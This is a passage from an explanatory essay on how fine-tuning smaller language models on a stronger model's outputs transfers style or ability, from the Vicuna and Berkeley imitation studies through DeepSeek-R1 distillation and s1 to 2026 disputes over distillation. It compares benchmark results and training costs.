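Training on the full dataset closed 34% of the gap in MMLU score between the 7B model and GPT-3.5, and 22% of the gap for the 13B model. These gains are substantial, but GPT-3.5 was still far ahead.

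The 7B results support the Berkeley team's distinction between style and knowledge. Training on the 3,000 selected conversations closed 62% of the gap in chat quality but only 6% of the gap on MMLU. Using 77 times as much data left the chat score almost unchanged but raised the MMLU score by another ten points.

Both groups trained the same LLaMA models, mainly on ShareGPT data, and tested them on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. Only one group found a gain, but their training differed in several ways.

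| | Berkeley study | Vicuna (full dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest dataset | 150M tokens | 370M tokens |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Total text processed | 150M tokens | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Examples per weight update | 32 | 128 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the Berkeley team also scaled each update by the size of the weight. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, since the 7B model gained nine points from 184 million tokens, not much more than Berkeley's maximum. Neither group varied the other settings one at a time, so their results do not show which of those settings mattered.

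A third group, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), agreed with Zheng and colleagues. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, they fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on a public copy of the ShareGPT data. The model's MMLU score, measured without worked examples in the prompt, rose from 42.3% to 49.3%. Its score rose from 14.5% to 27.0% on school mathematics problems and from 28.6% to 34.1% on programming. But it fell from 43.2 to 30.5 on TyDiQA, which tests question answering in 11 languages, with a passage supplied for each question. Broad imitation can therefore raise some benchmark scores and lower others.

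A higher MMLU score still does not prove that the student model acquired knowledge from ChatGPT. Wang, Ivison and colleagues also trained LLaMA 13B on Flan V2, a collection of older language-processing datasets with human-written instructions and no chatbot-written answers. The model's MMLU score rose to 50.6%, slightly higher than with ShareGPT.

### Larger models and other kinds of training

The Berkeley experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so they did not test what imitation does for a stronger base model. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA 65B on a mixture of human-written data and text from OpenAI's models. It was much better than the smaller versions but did not overtake ChatGPT. Even when they picked their best model for each test, the average was 87% of ChatGPT's performance. These results fit the Berkeley team's emphasis on the base model.

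A smaller concern is that the ten seed questions for the narrow dataset came from the validation set of Natural Questions, the part researchers use to check a model during development. Ten questions are too few to explain a gain of seven points, but they made the training data closely resemble the test. Imitation therefore reached 64% under conditions where the team knew exactly what the test would look like.

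Gudibande and colleagues named two further limits of their study. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during training, which would inflate its scores and make the gap look wider than it was. They also trained their models only to reproduce ChatGPT's answers. They did not test having the teacher model grade the student model's own attempts so that the student could learn from the grades, nor did they test more deliberate ways of choosing what to ask the teacher.

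## When training on a stronger model's outputs transfers ability

Gudibande and colleagues trained fairly weak base models on ChatGPT's ordinary chat answers, and benchmark scores barely changed. In later experiments, some student models improved a great deal. The results differed mainly because of the kind of outputs the teacher model produced and how capable the student's base model already was.

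### From short answers to full working

Microsoft published an early counterexample in June 2023. *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 13B, one of the base models in the Berkeley study, on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. The requests came from the Flan V2 collection, with added instructions such as to think step by step and justify the answer, so the training data included explanations as well as results. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7%, ChatGPT 48.9% and Vicuna-13B 23.3%. On AGIEval, which consists of university entrance and professional exams, Orca scored 41.7%, ChatGPT 47.2% and Vicuna 29.3%.

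Explanations may not be the only reason for Orca's gains. Its training set also had about 85 times as many answers as Vicuna's first one, and Flan tasks look more like exam questions than ShareGPT conversations do.

A stronger test came with reasoning models, which write out a long "trace" of working before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, together with six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on R1's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. That is 4.3 billion tokens in all, about a thousand times as much text as Alpaca's data. Roughly 600,000 examples are reasoning problems. DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each problem and kept only those that reached the right answer. Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU-hours and cost $10,000 by the paper's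 estimate.

DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this was distillation but not imitation. The students were open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family.

The company also trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, without a teacher. It used more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, an automatic check scores the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The table compares the results on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school mathematics contest), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions).

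| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's own assistant version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after training on R1's output | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores for Alibaba's version. They are only an approximate baseline, because DeepSeek started from the plain base model. Measured from those scores, distillation closed 86% of the gap to the teacher on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA. By comparison, ShareGPT training had closed 22% of the MMLU gap between LLaMA 13B and GPT-3.5.

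The transfer can be uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times the 9.3% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But on GPQA, which also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, it scored 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9%.

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test in the comparison, but only because a bigger model, R1, had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, excluding the pre-training of its base model. They concluded that distillation is economical, but that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

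### A thousand examples on a strong base

Two university projects in January 2025 got large gains from far less data by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *Sky-T1* (NovaSky, 2025), from a Berkeley team, used 17,000 examples written by Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Muennighoff and colleagues, who included Tatsunori Hashimoto of the Alpaca team, used 1,000 examples written by Google's Gemini.

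They began with 59,029 questions and had Gemini write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. After discarding badly formatted examples, they removed the questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring problems with long traces. Their paper compares the resulting model with others built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, including Bespoke-32B, which was trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1.

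| Model | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% for the starting model to 50.0% for s1 is a rise from eight correct answers to 15. The researchers raised this to 17 with a program that added the word "Wait" to the model's trace whenever it was about to end its reasoning, which often led it to recheck its work.

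Choosing the examples carefully seemed to matter, since a random 1,000 from the same pool gave only 36.7% on AIME. All 59,000 gave 53.3%, just one problem more than the chosen thousand, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so more data could still help substantially. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that adding examples kept improving the student, even when the researchers picked them at random. The R1-trained 32B model, with 800 times as many examples as s1, also scored much higher. Its different teacher probably accounts for part of that lead, since Bespoke-32B beat Sky-T1 by 20 points on AIME with the same number of examples.

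The advertised costs are calculated like those of Alpaca and Vicuna. NovaSky's $450 covers 19 hours on eight H100s (Nvidia's successor to the A100), or about $2.96 per GPU-hour. TechCrunch reported that s1 cost under $50. The final s1 training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost about $21 at NovaSky's rate.

The s1 figure excludes Gemini's 59,029 answers, the Qwen models' attempts at the questions and Anthropic's Claude's grading of those attempts. It also excludes the other training runs that justified the choice of examples. One of those runs, on all 59,000 examples, took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as the final run.

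Pre-training is again the largest omission. Alibaba reports training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. The 32B model needed around 2.5 million H100-hours, by the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and assuming the processors reach 40% of their peak speed. That is about 350,000 times as many as s1's final run used. For Vicuna, the ratio was about 700.

Those trillions of tokens may explain why a thousand examples were enough. Muennighoff and colleagues think pre-training had already exposed the base model to large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. This is close to the Berkeley team's account of knowledge, but Qwen2.5 had far more to activate than LLaMA did.

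### Style or reasoning?

If a thousand examples only activate an ability the model already has, their form might matter more than their content. s1 reports that only 53.6% of the answers in its training set were correct by its own grading.

*Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) examined 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and found the same phrases recurring. They marked the discovery of an error ("Wait"), a check ("Let me check"), a new approach ("What if") or a conclusion ("Now I see how"). Over 96% of the traces used at least three of these four types.

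They then built two training sets of about 18,000 examples each. R1 wrote one, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote the other when prompted to work through fixed stages and use those phrases. Both sets contained only traces with correct answers. The researchers fine-tuned three models on these sets, with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

Both sets of traces produced large gains. R1's traces raised the 3B model's score on MATH-500 by more than 31 points, and each set more than tripled the 8B model's score on AIME. Models trained on GPT-4o's outputs came close to those trained on R1's and in some cases matched them. Training on traces that the researchers had altered to end in a wrong answer still improved the student model.

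Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns. The "style" they studied includes backtracking and checking, whereas the Berkeley team measured lists and a confident tone. A model that writes "Let me check" and then redoes the sum may catch a mistake. Their student models also wrote much longer traces, so they did more computation on each problem. Habits like these can be easy to copy and still raise accuracy on problems with definite answers, which a habit of writing summary paragraphs cannot do.

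*Shape of Thought* (2025) also found gains from training only on traces with wrong final answers, and in some cases students learned more from them than from solutions written by people. The paper suggests that many such traces contain mostly valid steps, and that a student learns more easily from a language model's text because it is closer to what the student would write anyway. In support of the second explanation, human solutions became more useful after a model paraphrased them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) similarly found that students learned less when the teacher's style of reasoning changed, even though its answers stayed largely correct.

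In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the six R1-trained students reasoning tasks that people had also done, to find what the students had failed to copy. R1 tends to write longer traces for problems on which people spend more time, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.53 for the assistant versions of the students' base models, but only 0.34 for the students. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as those assistant versions.

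The researchers call this superficial mimicry. But the students also got more answers right, averaging 90.0% compared with 85.7%. The gain was largest on syllogisms, from 83.9% to 96.4%. On everyday judgments about causes, the average rose only from 64.8% to 67.1%, and three of the six students did worse than the assistant versions. Hu and colleagues have good evidence that distillation did not teach the students when to think hard, but it may still have taught them to solve more problems.

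### A stronger teacher can be a worse one

The student also has to be able to follow the teacher, and more capable students evidently make better use of the same correct text. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 correct solutions, showed student models the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each, and had them finish the rest. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, one with 1.7 billion 85.5%, and one with 4 billion 91.9%. On the solutions that had given the smallest model the most trouble, it succeeded 48.0% of the time and the largest model 84.8%.

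Better-looking training data may even harm a small model. *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, compared polished mathematics answers from a stronger model with answers the small model had generated itself. The polished answers received higher quality ratings, but training on them could leave the small model worse at mathematics. According to the paper, this was because the stronger model's way of setting out a solution was harder for the small one to learn.

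Sharing an origin with the student can matter more than the teacher's strength. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher guides them token by token. One 7B student learned much more from a 7B teacher of the same origin than from a more accurate 14B teacher of a different origin. On long mathematics problems, the 14B teacher produced almost no significant gain. The result may not carry over to training on text alone. On-policy distillation usually requires the teacher's probabilities, which an imitator lacks, and DeepSeek's students gained a lot from a teacher of a different family.

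### What better base models achieved

The Berkeley team had advised developers of open models to improve the base model. Meta's Llama 3 allowed a fair test of that advice about a year later, because its smallest version was about the same size as the LLaMA 7B that both university groups had used.

Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024. Its assistant version scored 68.4% on MMLU, according to *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (2024), just short of GPT-3.5's 70.0%. It was well ahead of GPT-3.5 on school mathematics (79.6% to 57.1%) and programming (62.2% to 48.1%). The GPT-3.5 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and the two companies used somewhat different prompts in their tests.

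Most of the improvement on MMLU came before any fine-tuning. The base version of Llama 3 8B already scored about 67%, while LLaMA 7B scored 35%. Better pre-training closed around nine-tenths of the gap to GPT-3.5, whereas fine-tuning on the full ShareGPT dataset had closed about a third. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on more than 15 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as LLaMA 7B, using about 1.3 million GPU-hours on H100s. The Berkeley advice was sound, but a university group could not have followed it on a $600 budget.

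Reinforcement learning also depends on the base model. Guo and colleagues report that in DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Substantial gains appeared only when the team moved to base models with 32 billion parameters or more.

Better pre-training and distillation overlap, however, because pre-training data increasingly includes text written by other models, which some developers add on purpose. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with only 3.8 billion parameters that scored 69% on MMLU after training on filtered web pages and text generated by language models.

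Other developers collect a stronger model's outputs along with the rest of their web data. DeepSeek pre-trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, all from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues found that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and they accept that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly, though they do not estimate how much. Llama 3 8B had less opportunity to benefit this way, because Meta gives its data cutoff as March 2023, the month Alpaca and Vicuna appeared.

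### The allegations of 2026

By 2026, large companies were in dispute over imitation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about 300 times the number of examples in Alpaca's dataset. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, US government agencies described distillation as the core of such companies' strategy.

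If Anthropic's counts are right, the three companies cannot have benefited equally. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek number less than a fifth of the examples it produced with its own model for the R1 students, while those attributed to MiniMax would be 16 times as numerous as those examples. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the gain. The s1 experiment got a large improvement from 1,000 examples, and an exchange may serve purposes other than supplying text to copy. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. The Berkeley study did not test this use of a teacher model.

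In DeepSeek's earlier account of R1, Guo and colleagues write that they did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training. To show that reasoning can develop without a teacher model's reasoning traces, they also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version. On the 2025 contest, held after Qwen2-Math-7B's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

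This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce some reasoning ability by itself. But a 7B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, using a newer Qwen base, scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, so the evidence doesn't show that distillation is unimportant. It also doesn't rebut Anthropic's charge, which concerns later conduct.

Whatever the cause, open models had by then come close to closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average.
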